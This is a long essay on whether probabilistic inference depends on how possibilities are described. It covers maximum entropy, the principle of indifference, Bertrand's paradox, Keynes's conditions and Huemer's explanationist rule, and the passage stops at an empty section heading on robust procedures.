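# Does a Sound Inference Depend on How the World Is Described? Representation Dependence and the Search for a Canonical Language

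## How a conclusion can change with the description

A rule for forming beliefs or making choices is representation dependent if its answer to a question changes when only the description of the situation changes. The descriptions may differ in vocabulary, in how they divide up the possibilities, or in the scale they use to measure a quantity. Philosophers of probability, statisticians and decision theorists have run into this problem, mostly when looking for rules that would tell a person with little evidence what to think. Plenty of evidence can correct a bad starting point, but when there is hardly any, the conclusion depends heavily on the description.

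In 1961 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a "criterion of linguistic invariance" for methods of inductive inference and used it to defend the method he preferred. A commentator, Barker, pointed out in the same publication that this method also failed the criterion. Decades later the computer scientists Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, gave the idea a general definition and asked which rules satisfy it. They begin with two examples, one about colours and one about birds.

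### Colours and birds

A description, or representation, is the set of possibilities, predicates or variables that someone uses to represent a situation. A state is one possibility specified as fully as the description allows. If the only proposition in the vocabulary is "the object is colourful", there are two states, colourful and not colourful. A partition divides the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which is true. The states form the finest partition that the description allows, and coarser partitions group some states together.

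A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences over the states of a description should add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the states where it holds. A person's prior is the set of credences they hold before taking the evidence under discussion into account.

Where should a prior come from when there is no evidence to speak of? The oldest answer is the principle of indifference, on which alternatives that the evidence does not distinguish get equal credence. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its name in 1921, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) remarks, he was no friend of it. Maximum entropy extends the same idea to cases where a person knows something but not enough to fix the answer. The entropy of a distribution that gives credence $p_i$ to state $i$ is

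$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when one state has all the credence, and it reaches its highest value, $\log_2 n$, when $n$ states share the credence equally. The maximum entropy rule, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known constraints. *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson 2023) reprints a passage in which he argued that this distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". With no constraints, the rule gives every state equal credence, as indifference over the states does, so a proposition that holds in $k$ of $n$ states gets credence $k/n$.

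If every possible state is treated as equally likely, the probability of a proposition can depend on the vocabulary used to describe the states. Suppose that nobody has any information about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only proposition, there are two states, and the probability that the object is colourful is 1/2. If the vocabulary instead contains "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means "red or blue or green", there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because each of the three propositions can be true or false independently of the others (an object may be partly red and partly blue). The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability is 7/8.

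Putting 1/2 on the colourless state and 1/14 on each of the other seven would keep the answer 1/2 in the richer vocabulary. The rule excludes this distribution because its entropy is about 2.40 bits, less than the uniform distribution's 3 bits. If the colours exclude one another, there are four states (red, blue, green, colourless), and the same calculation gives 3/4.

*Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) gives a version about Mars, with the added constraint that the probability of life there is at most 0.9. Maximum entropy assigns probability 1/2 to "there is life on Mars", but 3/4 if that proposition is replaced with "there is plant life on Mars or there is animal life on Mars".

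In the bird example, we know that half of birds fly, and there are two reasonable ways to write this down. One vocabulary has "bird" and "fly", with the constraint Pr(fly | bird) = 1/2. The other has "bird" and "flying-bird", with the constraint Pr(flying-bird | bird) = 1/2 and the requirement that every flying-bird is a bird, which rules out one of the four combinations of the two terms.

| Vocabulary | States | Credence in each state | Credence in "bird" |
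|---|---|---|---|
| bird, fly | bird that flies; bird that does not; non-bird that flies; non-bird that does not | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| bird, flying-bird | flying bird; other bird; non-bird | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In each row, the uniform distribution satisfies the constraint because it gives equal credence to birds that fly and those that do not, so it is the maximum entropy answer.

Let $b$ be the credence in "bird" and $h(b) = -b\log_2 b - (1-b)\log_2(1-b)$ the entropy of the question whether the thing is a bird. Splitting the birds evenly into fliers and non-fliers adds $b$ to the entropy. The bird-and-fly vocabulary splits the non-birds in the same way, so the total is $h(b) + b + (1-b)$, which is highest at $b = 1/2$. The flying-bird vocabulary does not split the non-birds, so the total is $h(b) + b$, which is highest at $b = 2/3$. The credence in "bird" rises without any new information about how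 common birds are, because the second vocabulary distinguishes fliers from non-fliers only among birds.

### Which changes ought to matter

Many changes of description are harmless. For example, a height of 6 feet is about 1.83 metres, and each height in feet matches exactly one in metres. Credence spread evenly over a range in feet is still spread evenly after conversion to metres, because conversion multiplies every height by the same number.

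Irrelevant vocabulary doesn't change the answers maximum entropy gives either. If we add "today is Tuesday" to a vocabulary containing only "colourful", there are four states, two of them colourful, so the answer is still 1/2. Halpern and Koller observe that maximum entropy gives the same answers whenever the new description splits every old state into the same number of finer ones. In one sense, then, the claim that maximum entropy depends on language is false, and *What You See Is What You Get* (2014) lists it among three widely held misunderstandings of maximum entropy. But the answers in the colour and bird examples do depend on the description, because there the new description splits the old states unevenly.

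Other rules besides maximum entropy can also depend on the description, and some change their answer even when the added vocabulary is irrelevant. An obvious rival, the "centre of mass" rule, averages over all the distributions that fit the constraints. If a coin is known to land heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, this rule gives the midpoint, 0.75. Jaeger points out that the answer changes if the vocabulary also contains the proposition that the coin is a quarter, even though nobody knows anything about that. Averaging over the distributions on the four resulting states gives about 0.73. Maximum entropy gives 0.6 in both vocabularies, which many people will find a stranger estimate.

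Other changes of description smuggle in information, and there a change in the answer is perfectly proper. Suppose that a translation sends two separate propositions, "it rained" and "the street is wet", to the single proposition "it was wet out". The old description had a state in which the street was wet without rain. The new one has nothing to match it, so anyone who adopts the new description has in effect ruled that state out. Halpern and Koller exclude such cases by requiring a faithful translation, a mapping between descriptions that preserves exactly which statements entail which. Formally, a mapping $f$ from the propositions of one description to those of another, which respects "not" and "or", is faithful when

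$$S \text{ entails } T \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(S) \text{ entails } f(T).$$

In the bird example, the four combinations of "bird" and "flying-bird" include an impossible state, a flying-bird that is not a bird. Translation into "bird" and "fly" would eliminate this state, but the translation is faithful if the state is excluded beforehand. "Non-bird" then corresponds to two states, "non-bird that flies" and "non-bird that does not fly".

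The remaining cases are harder because the translation is faithful and the answer still changes. Translating "colourful" as "red or blue or green" adds no information about the object, in the sense that no new statement about its being colourful follows, yet the probability that it is colourful rises from 1/2 to 3/4 or 7/8. The probability theorist Terrence Fine complained in 1973 that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their subdivisions, but that the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which it starts from.

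Faithfulness is not a perfect test of whether a translation adds no information, as an example from Halpern and Koller shows. Suppose we know that something has a property Q, and we translate this as "something has Q, and so do $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on up to $c_{100}$". The hundred names might all refer to one object, so the longer statement logically guarantees only that at least one thing has Q. Still, most people would become more confident that another object $d$ has Q, particularly in a small domain, and it would be odd to call them irrational. Halpern and Koller keep their definition, partly because arguments like theirs seem to apply to any reasonable substitute, and partly because the translations that cause trouble in the colour case are very natural.

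### Where the dependence comes in

Once a person has a prior, the description no longer matters. The standard way to update on evidence is conditioning, which sets to zero the credence in every state the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

A person gives credence 1/4 to each of the four states in the bird-and-fly vocabulary. In the flying-bird vocabulary, the same opinions are 1/4 for a flying bird, 1/4 for another bird and 1/2 for a non-bird. The person then learns that the thing is not a flying bird. In the bird-and-fly vocabulary, three states remain with 1/3 each, and the thing is a bird in one of them. In the flying-bird vocabulary, the remaining credences of 1/4 and 1/2 scale up to 1/3 and 2/3. The credence that the thing is a bird is therefore 1/3 in both vocabularies.

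The general argument takes one line. Let $\mu$ be the credences in one description and $\nu$ the credences in the other, and suppose that they match, so that $\nu(f(S)) = \mu(S)$ for every proposition $S$. Since $f$ respects "and",

$$\mu(T \mid S) = \frac{\mu(T \cap S)}{\mu(S)} = \frac{\nu(f(T) \cap f(S))}{\nu(f(S))} = \nu(f(T) \mid f(S)).$$

Credences that match before the evidence therefore match after it, unless the evidence had credence zero, which leaves the fraction undefined. One remedy is to approach the evidence through a sequence of less specific propositions, each with positive credence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that different sequences can lead to different results. The conclusion can then depend on the description again. The usual example is learning that a random point on a globe lies on a certain great circle. Approximating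 the circle by a thin band of constant width gives different credences about where on the circle the point lies than approximating it by a thin wedge between two meridians.

"Half of birds fly" constrains the probabilities themselves rather than ruling out states. The usual way to extend conditioning to such evidence is to move from the prior $\mu$ to the distribution $\mu'$ that satisfies the constraint and has the smallest relative entropy, $\sum_x \mu'(x)\log(\mu'(x)/\mu(x))$, a measure of distance from $\mu$. Halpern and Koller show that this procedure, like conditioning, respects faithful translation. Maximum entropy is the same procedure applied to a uniform prior. They therefore trace the fault to the prior, since an inference rule of this kind gives the same answers under a faithful translation if and only if the priors it starts from match under that translation. Maximum entropy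 fails this condition in the bird example because a uniform prior on three bird states does not match a uniform prior on four.

If the person had started with a probability of 1/3 for each state of the flying-bird vocabulary, then after learning that the thing is not a flying bird, they would have given "bird" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The difference comes entirely from the starting probabilities.

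This also explains why the problem often goes unnoticed. Someone who already has definite opinions about where an object is can express them in Cartesian or polar coordinates, and the two priors will match because they express the same opinions. The problem arises when someone has no such opinions and wants to get them from the description. It mainly affects objective Bayesians, who want a rule for doing this. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, so they can do without such a rule, but they then have little to say against someone whose prior is coherent but bizarre.

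### Three ways to respond

One response is to demand invariance, which means accepting a rule only if it gives the same answer under a stated class of changes of description. This demand is appealing in science. In *Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology*, Favretti (2018) holds that two scientists who observe the same system and share the same initial information should reach the same probabilistic description of it, and calls this a "minimal objectivity requirement."

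Invariance limits what a rule can conclude, however. Jaeger describes a way to make a rule like maximum entropy invariant by merging all the states that the constraints do not distinguish and applying the rule only to the resulting coarse partition. In the Mars case the constraint mentions only life, so both vocabularies reduce to "life" and "no life", and both give 1/2. But the method leaves open how that 1/2 divides between plants and animals, so the credence in plant life can lie anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Oddly, a constraint that the probability of life is at most 0.999 still yields 1/2, but with no constraint at all there is no partition to work with, and the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The repaired rule therefore gives no answer to the original question about the colourful object, and general theorems show that full invariance always brings a limitation of this sort.

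Another response is to single out a canonical description, one that some principle marks as the right one to apply the rule to. Dependence on the description would then be harmless, because a wrong conclusion could be blamed on using the wrong description. This response works only if such a principle can be justified, and many philosophers think a canonical language is unattainable for arguments of real interest, whether scientific or everyday. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos also worried that, because progress in science often changes the vocabulary, a theory's degree of support would change with the language it is stated in. The difficulty arises even when we have evidence, since Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue" makes predictions from observed instances depend on the choice of vocabulary.

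The remaining option is to accept the dependence and argue that it is reasonable. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská, who had done much to justify maximum entropy, argued in 1997 that whether someone represents a matter as one proposition or as a disjunction of two is relevant information. Williamson defends a similar position, arguing that languages evolve to represent the world efficiently and so provide implicit evidence about it.

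A critical review of Williamson's work, *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?*, shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of language. Suppose that a person's probability of being ill lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If the only states are "ill" and "not ill", maximum entropy gives 0.4. If the healthy are divided into susceptible and immune, it gives 1/3. With further distinctions, including grades of illness, the answer can fall anywhere in the permitted range. The review also reports Williamson's reply, that a language with dozens of words for snow is evidence about the climate where its speakers live. That seems right up to a point, but it is much less convincing for a vocabulary that a researcher drew up last week. Even an old language may be rich in distinctions that people care about, and these need not track how often things happen.

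Halpern and Koller imagine two agents who carry different sensors and so describe the world differently. Both can talk about the distance to a certain tree, and neither has yet made an observation. If vocabulary counts as evidence, the agents may reasonably disagree about the distance, and each should change its mind if they swap sensors, still without having looked. Halpern and Koller find that hard to believe, but they also think it is too strong to demand invariance under every faithful translation. They suggest that an inference rule should give the same conclusions when "colourful" is replaced by "red or blue or green", but need not do so when "red" is replaced by "sparrow". The definition of a faithful translation does not determine which replacements are reasonable, so someone still has to decide.

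## Spreading belief equally over alternatives

Keynes showed that the principle of indifference leads to contradictions if we apply it without restrictions. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. We have no reason to prefer "the book is red" to "the book is not red", so each gets probability 1/2. By the same reasoning, "the book is black" and "the book is blue" each get 1/2. These three colours exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2.

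The same problem arises with alternatives that look more comparable than "red" and "not red", which lumps many colours together. Suppose we know nothing about the sizes or populations of countries. Then a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. We also have no reason to prefer "he lives in the British Isles" to "he lives in France", so these should be equally likely too. But the British Isles consist of Great Britain and Ireland, so he must be twice as likely to live there as in France. Keynes found it implausible that having names for two parts of the British Isles could be evidence that more people live there, which puts him at odds with Williamson's much later view that a vocabulary carries evidence about the world.

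### Keynes's repair

Keynes kept the principle but required, first, that the evidence be symmetric, so that if we know something relevant about one alternative, we know something corresponding about each of the others. Deciding what is relevant takes judgement. If we draw balls from an urn with a magnet, and the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, the difference in material matters. If we draw by hand, we ignore the difference in colour, but only because we have judged it irrelevant. Keynes did not think any rule could replace that judgement.

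He also required the alternatives to be indivisible. They must share a form, $\phi(a)$, $\phi(b)$ and so on, such as "the man lives in country $a$". An alternative $\phi(a)$ is divisible if we know that it is equivalent to "$\phi(b)$ or $\phi(c)$", where $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(c)$ exclude each other and the evidence leaves both possible.

This blocks both contradictions. "The book is red" and "the book is not red" have no suitable form in common, so the principle doesn't apply to them. If the British Isles count as a country, then "the man lives in the British Isles" splits into two alternatives of the same form, so we can't use the principle to give it the same probability as "the man lives in France".

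Whether an alternative is divisible depends on the form we choose. Suppose we know that the man lives in Great Britain, Ireland or France. If the form is "he lives in country $a$", and we define "country" so that no country contains two others, there are three indivisible alternatives and France gets 1/3. The United Kingdom still included all of Ireland when Keynes published his book in 1921, so if the form is "he lives in sovereign state $a$", there are two indivisible alternatives and France gets 1/2. Both lists pass Keynes's test. The test stops us from mixing the partitions but doesn't determine which to use, so the principle still needs a privileged partition from somewhere else.

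The principle is harder to apply to quantities that vary continuously, because every range of values contains smaller ranges. For a point on a line, Keynes suggested cutting the line into $m$ intervals of some fixed length and taking as alternatives "the point lies in the $x$th interval". Half an interval doesn't have the required length, so it isn't an alternative of the same form, and the principle applies. Frank Ramsey (1922) singled out this passage when he argued that Keynes had failed to state conditions that make the principle valid. One problem is that intervals of equal length on one scale can be very unequal in length on another.

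### Cubes, wine and chords

Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides up to 1 foot long. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot? Spreading credence evenly over the possible side lengths gives 1/2. But a side of at most half a foot is equivalent to a face area of at most 1/4 square foot, and to a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot. Spreading credence evenly over the possible areas gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over the possible volumes gives 1/8.

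A reparametrization replaces a quantity with a one-to-one function of it, as when we describe a cube by its volume instead of its side. Changing from feet to metres preserves an even spread, but changing from side to volume does not, because the smaller half of the sides corresponds to only an eighth of the volumes. An even spread over sides puts half of our credence on the smallest eighth of the volumes and only about 4% on the largest eighth. In general, an even spread over the $k$th power of the side gives the small cubes a probability of $(1/2)^k$, so by choosing $k$ we can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

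The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who devised the factory, regards it as settled that the principle of indifference cannot fix unique probabilities. An older puzzle makes the same point without any powers. A mixture contains wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water lies somewhere between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that it is at most 2? With an even spread over that ratio,

$$P = \frac{2 - 1/3}{3 - 1/3} = \frac{5}{8}.$$

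We could just as well have described the mixture by the ratio of water to wine, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. The event is now that this ratio is at least 1/2, and an even spread gives

$$P = \frac{3 - 1/2}{3 - 1/3} = \frac{15}{16}.$$

| Quantity with even credence | Range | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| side of the cube (feet) | 0 to 1 | at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| area of a face (square feet) | 0 to 1 | at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
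| volume of the cube (cubic feet) | 0 to 1 | at most 1/8 | 1/8 |
| wine divided by water | 1/3 to 3 | at most 2 | 5/8 |
| water divided by wine | 1/3 to 3 | at least 1/2 | 15/16 |
| wine's share of the mixture | 1/4 to 3/4 | at most 2/3 | 5/6 |

The last row is not the only answer that treats the two liquids alike. An even spread over the logarithm of the ratio does too, and it gives about 0.82.

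Joseph Bertrand's problem of 1889 asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Let the circle have radius 1. The sides of the triangle lie at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. There are at least three ways to be indifferent:

- **Ends of the chord.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
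- **Distance from the centre.** Fix the direction of the chord and let its distance from the centre be anything between 0 and 1. The chord is long enough if that distance is under 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
- **Midpoint.** Let the midpoint be anywhere in the disc. The chord is long enough if the midpoint falls in the inner disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

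The chord puzzle is much the same as the cube factory. The probability that the chord lies within a distance $t$ of the centre is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin t$ if credence is spread evenly over the positions of its ends, $t$ if over its distance from the centre, and $t^2$ if over the position of its midpoint. Each method spreads credence evenly over a different function of the same distance.

Once someone says how they will draw the chord, the answer is usually clear. For instance, two spins of a pointer at the centre pick out the chord's two ends and give 1/3. But Bertrand didn't specify a method, and the principle is supposed to work when we lack that kind of information. Jaynes thought the question does have a unique answer, 1/2, because Bertrand specified neither the size nor the position of the circle, though critics dispute this. Keynes said that a "chord" here is really the limit of a thin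 strip, and that the three solutions use strips of different shapes, so they solve different problems. For a chord with no width, he thought the principle gives no answer.

### Replies that keep the principle

An old suggestion is to count only the smallest intervals that anyone could physically distinguish, which makes the alternatives finite. Keynes pointed out that we may not know how many such intervals there are, and that counting them might be one more conventional scale. Bertrand himself wanted to exclude infinite sets of alternatives. That would rule out the chord and cube examples but not the British Isles example, which involves only three places.

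Roger White gives a more ambitious reply. He argues that the paradoxes give us no reason to reject the principle of indifference, because we can derive an absurdity without using it. Suppose a factory makes squares with sides of up to 2 feet. Call a square "small" if its side is at most 1 foot, and so its area is at most 1 square foot. Call it "large" if its side is more than 1 foot, and "medium" if its area is between 1 and 2 square feet. Our evidence seems to be symmetric between small and large, which cover equal ranges of side length, and between small and medium, which cover equal ranges of area. So it should also be symmetric between large and medium. But every medium square is large and many large squares are not medium, so the evidence must support "large" more strongly. At least one of our judgements of symmetry was therefore wrong, and we found this out without assigning any credences.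 So in the paradoxes, the evidence lacks the symmetry that the principle requires.

Even if White's defence saves the principle, it's hard to see when we could safely apply it if we can't tell whether the evidence is symmetric in a case as simple as this. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, accepts the principle but rejects White's defence, arguing that it relies on false premises and sacrifices something that believers in the principle probably value as much as the principle itself. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, also argues that the defence fails.

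There is a more specific problem with the step from "symmetric with small" to "symmetric with each other". It is valid if symmetry means that the evidence supports two propositions equally. It isn't valid if symmetry means only that the evidence supports neither more than the other, because some propositions may be incomparable. Suppose that our evidence is too thin to decide between two opinions about the factory:

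| | small | medium | large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion favouring small squares | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Opinion favouring large squares | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two opinions disagree about whether small is more likely than large and whether it is more likely than medium, so the evidence supports neither side more in either comparison. But both opinions make large more likely than medium, and that is not absurd.

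If White takes symmetry to mean equal support, having no reason to prefer either alternative no longer shows that the evidence is symmetric, since the two might be incomparable. The principle would then require equal credence in equally well supported propositions, which few people would deny, but it would give no guidance in cases of ignorance. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, distinguishes the principle that Keynes and White defend, which covers only evidentially symmetric propositions, from a stronger one that gives equal credence to every possibility a person recognises when there is no evidence. White's defence does not support the stronger principle, which is the one that would supply a prior automatically.

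Gyenis and Rédei, in *Defusing Bertrand's Paradox* (2015), approach the matter from the mathematics. A probability space consists of a set of outcomes, the events made up of those outcomes, and a probability for each event. We can relabel the outcomes, calling each cube by its volume instead of its side, and carry the probabilities over with the labels. Then the small cubes have the same probability as before. If we start with an even spread over sides, the spread over volumes has density $\frac{1}{3}v^{-2/3}$, and the chance of a volume of at most 1/8 is

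$$\int_0^{1/8} \tfrac{1}{3}v^{-2/3}\,dv = \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{1/3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Bertrand's paradox arises only if we relabel the outcomes and then spread credence evenly over the new labels, which produces a different probability space. Relabelling alone doesn't change the outcomes' probabilities, but Bertrand found that an even distribution may not stay even under the new labels. This seems right, and it fits Halpern and Koller's finding that inference is safe once two priors match. But someone who doesn't have a prior still has to decide which space to start with.

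Liu's *How to be indifferent* compares the paradoxes to a general dispute about evidence. Permissivists think the same evidence can allow more than one fully rational set of credences, while impermissivists think it always allows only one. Liu models a defence of the principle of indifference on each camp's usual arguments. A permissivist could naturally say that 1/2 and 1/4 are both reasonable answers about the cube, provided that nobody gives both at once, and an impermissivist that only one can be right, even if we can't tell which.

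I think the permissivist version risks ruling out too little. It tells us to be indifferent on some scale or other, but indifference over a suitable power of the side length can give the small cubes any probability between 0 and 1. Unless we can restrict the scales, the principle therefore rules out almost nothing about them. This objection doesn't refute the impermissivist, who still has to give a reason to think that one scale is right. Another option is to drop numerical probabilities, as Eva does in *Principles of Indifference* by reformulating the principle for comparisons of confidence.

 

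### The order of explanation

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer (2009) proposes choosing the partition by spreading credence evenly over the alternatives that come first in the order of explanation. In this order, causes come before their effects, earlier states before later ones, parts before wholes, and the physical states of a brain before the mental states that depend on them.

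In one of Huemer's examples, someone has drawn a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles. They made sure that a lamp was on if the marble was red and off otherwise, so "the lamp is on" and "the marble was red" must have the same probability. That probability is 1/2 if we spread belief equally over the lamp's two states, and 1/3 if we spread it equally over the three colors. Most people will find 1/3 more sensible, and Huemer's explanation is that the marble determined the state of the lamp. Similarly, suppose that scientists have put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Spreading belief equally over pain, pleasure and neither makes the probability of pain 1/3, whereas spreading it equally over the physical states makes it 0.025.

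Another case works like the cube factory. Sue drove 100 miles in between 1 and 2 hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. An even spread over durations gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took at most an hour and a half. An even spread over speeds gives 2/3, because a trip that short requires an average speed of at least 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 2/3, since over a fixed distance the speed explains the duration. He adds that the choice depends on which fact explains the other, not on which concept we define in terms of the other.

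This answer is less secure than the one about the lamp. If Sue had an appointment and adjusted her speed to arrive on time, the duration she was aiming for would explain her speed. Also, speed in miles per hour and pace in minutes per mile are two measures of the same fact, and neither explains the other. Sue's pace was between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes per mile, and a pace of 0.9 makes the trip an hour and a half, so an even spread over pace again gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took no longer than that. Knowing which fact explains the other therefore doesn't settle which scale to use. Huemer allows that his rule leaves some cases open, where the probabilities may be indeterminate or may need a further principle.

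The rule does better with discrete alternatives, and Climenhaga (2019), in *The structure of epistemic probabilities*, builds a more general account on the same idea. He holds that the basic probabilities, from which we should calculate all the others, are those of simple propositions given their possible direct explanations. He uses an example to show what can go wrong with the usual practice of starting from complete states. An urn contains one black ball and one white ball, and someone draws twice. If the first ball is black, they set it aside, so the second must be white. If the first is white, they set it aside and add a green ball, so the second is black or green. The three possible states are therefore black then white, white then black, and white then green.

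If we give each state 1/3, the probability that the first ball is black is 1/3, although the urn holds one ball of each colour. What might happen after the first draw has changed the probability of its result. If we follow the order of explanation, we give black and white 1/2 each on the first draw, then divide white's 1/2 equally between its two sequels. The three states get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Williamson also avoids the mistake, by adding a rule that maximises entropy over causes before effects. Climenhaga objects that this rule gets the right answer only by imitating the explanatory approach, and that it applies only when we know the causal order.

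### Chances and induction

Huemer's main use for the rule is to defend inductive reasoning. Suppose that a process always produces either A or B, and that it has produced A on each of the first $i$ trials. If we had started with equal credence in every possible sequence of outcomes, each sequence of length $i$ would have had probability $(1/2)^i$, and the probability of A on the next trial would be $(1/2)^{i+1}/(1/2)^i = 1/2$, however many As we had seen. We would never learn anything from experience. But Huemer argues that the process has some objective chance $c$ of producing A, and that this chance explains the outcomes. So we should spread credence evenly over the values of $c$, which gives

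$$P(\text{next is A} \mid i \text{ As}) = \frac{\int_0^1 c^{\,i+1}\,dc}{\int_0^1 c^{\,i}\,dc} = \frac{i+1}{i+2}.$$

After 98 As in a row, the probability of another is 99%.

The argument depends on a disputed view of chance. On a Humean view, laws and chances only summarise the pattern of particular events, so the events are explanatorily prior to them. Under Huemer's rule, we must then spread credence equally over sequences of events, and we again learn nothing about future events from past ones. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view, but a Humean could equally reject the rule.

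Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, asks why we should assume that the chance of an A stays the same over time. One hypothesis is that it is constant, and another is that it is constant through the $i$th observation and 0 afterwards. Both fit the first $i$ observations equally well, so those observations favour neither. If we start with equal credence in each, the probability of another A tends towards 1/2 as the run of As grows.

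This argument proves less than it appears to, because the rival hypothesis changes with $i$. Each rival puts the switch at a different time, so no two of them can both be true. If a prior gives some credence to a constant chance, it cannot give every rival as much, because the total would exceed 1. Under any fixed prior, the credence in a switch at exactly the $i$th observation must shrink towards zero as $i$ grows. Smithson has a stronger argument. If we spread credence evenly over all the ways the chance might vary with time, we learn nothing about its next value from its past ones, and the probability of A stays at 1/2.

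### When the explanatory order is unknown

Often we don't know what explains what. Smithson recounts Huemer's example of psychologists who have found a correlation between certain emotions and certain political beliefs. The emotions may influence the beliefs, the beliefs may influence the emotions, or the correlation may be a coincidence. Huemer first applies indifference to the three theories themselves, giving each a probability of 1/3, and then applies it within each theory, following that theory's order of explanation.

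Climenhaga does the same with his urn. Suppose we know which pairs of outcomes can occur together, but not which of the two draws comes first. If the draw with two possible results comes first, the three states get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as before. If the draw with three possible results comes first, they get 1/3 each. If we give the two orders equal credence, the states get the averages, 5/12, 7/24 and 7/24.

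Smithson finds it unclear how Huemer's rule applies to the cube factory, and it does seem to depend on how the factory works. If the workers cut blocks to a chosen length, the side comes first and the answer is 1/2. If they make hollow boxes from a measured weight of sheet metal, the area comes first and the answer is 1/4. If they cast solid cubes from a measured amount of molten metal, the volume comes first and the answer is 1/8. Looking at parts and wholes doesn't settle which quantity comes first, because a cube has edges but is also made of smaller pieces of metal.

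Since we know nothing about the factory, we might give each of these three methods 1/3. The average is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = \tfrac{7}{24} \approx 0.29.$$

But someone could point out that there are two ways to measure molten metal, by weight and by volume, and count four methods instead of three. Both ways of casting give 1/8, so the average becomes

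$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The answer changed because we divided one method into two, which is the same problem Keynes had with Ireland. In practice we would use what we know about factories to decide how likely each method is. That would be reasonable, but we would no longer be applying the principle of indifference.

The problem also arises for the laws of nature. Smithson notes that if we divide the possibilities into deterministic, probabilistic and Humean laws, each gets 1/3. If we first divide them into Humean and non-Humean laws, the Humean view gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Huemer meets a similar problem when he tries to allow for deterministic laws. If he gives 1/2 to determinism and divides that equally between "A always happens" and "A never happens", the probability of a second A after a single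 A is 83%, compared with 67% under the earlier formula. He calls the higher figure scarcely believable and considers other ways to divide the possibilities.

Theories that nobody has thought of yet also pose a difficulty. A chemist who knows about atoms but not their parts will apply the rule to atoms. Huemer says that we should use the most basic level we are aware of, and that on discovering a deeper one we should revise our credences to what they would have been had we known of it all along. This revision isn't conditioning, so the guarantee that matching credences stay matched does not cover it. Two chemists with the same measurements could disagree only because one has heard of electrons.

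Smithson proposes a condition much like Keynes's. A hypothesis is "level-specific" if no narrower hypothesis on the same explanatory level entails it, and we may be indifferent only between level-specific hypotheses or between groups that contain equally many of them. This explains why the three of clubs should get 1/52 and not 1/2, even though we can divide a pack into "the three of clubs" and "any other card". But the condition fails for laws. A deterministic law assigns one of two outcomes to each moment, while a probabilistic law assigns any chance between 0 and 1, so on the measure Smithson considers, the probabilistic laws get all the credence and the deterministic ones none. He concludes that this can't be a legitimate way to settle whether the world is deterministic, and that there seems to be no symmetric partition of the possible kinds of law.

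## Why full invariance leaves almost nothing to infer

Keynes, Huemer and Smithson all looked for the right partition to be indifferent over. Another approach is to look for a rule that needs no such partition because it gives the same answer whichever description a person starts from. Halpern and Koller found that such a rule could conclude very little beyond what the evidence logically guarantees, and that the exact amount depends on how much invariance a person demands.

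### Inference as narrowing down

Halpern and Koller start from a knowledge base, which is a set of constraints on probabilities, such as "the probability that a bird flies is at least 0.9". Usually many distributions fit the constraints. An inference procedure keeps some of these distributions and discards the rest, and its conclusions are the statements that hold in every distribution it keeps. If $A$ is the set of distributions that fit, and $I(A)$ is the set that the procedure keeps, the only requirements are

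$$I(A) \subseteq A, \qquad I(A) = \varnothing \ \text{ only if } \ A = \varnothing .$$

$K \models \theta$ means that the statement $\theta$ holds in every distribution that fits the knowledge base $K$, and $K \mathrel{|\!\sim} \theta$ means that it holds in every distribution the procedure keeps.

Logical entailment keeps every probability distribution that fits the premises, which makes it perfectly safe but very weak. If all we know is that a bird flies with probability at least 0.9, nothing follows about whether red birds fly, because some of the distributions that fit make every red bird flightless. Maximum entropy usually keeps a single distribution, in which red birds fly as often as other birds. Most people would want an inference rule to draw conclusions like this.

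### Robust procedures

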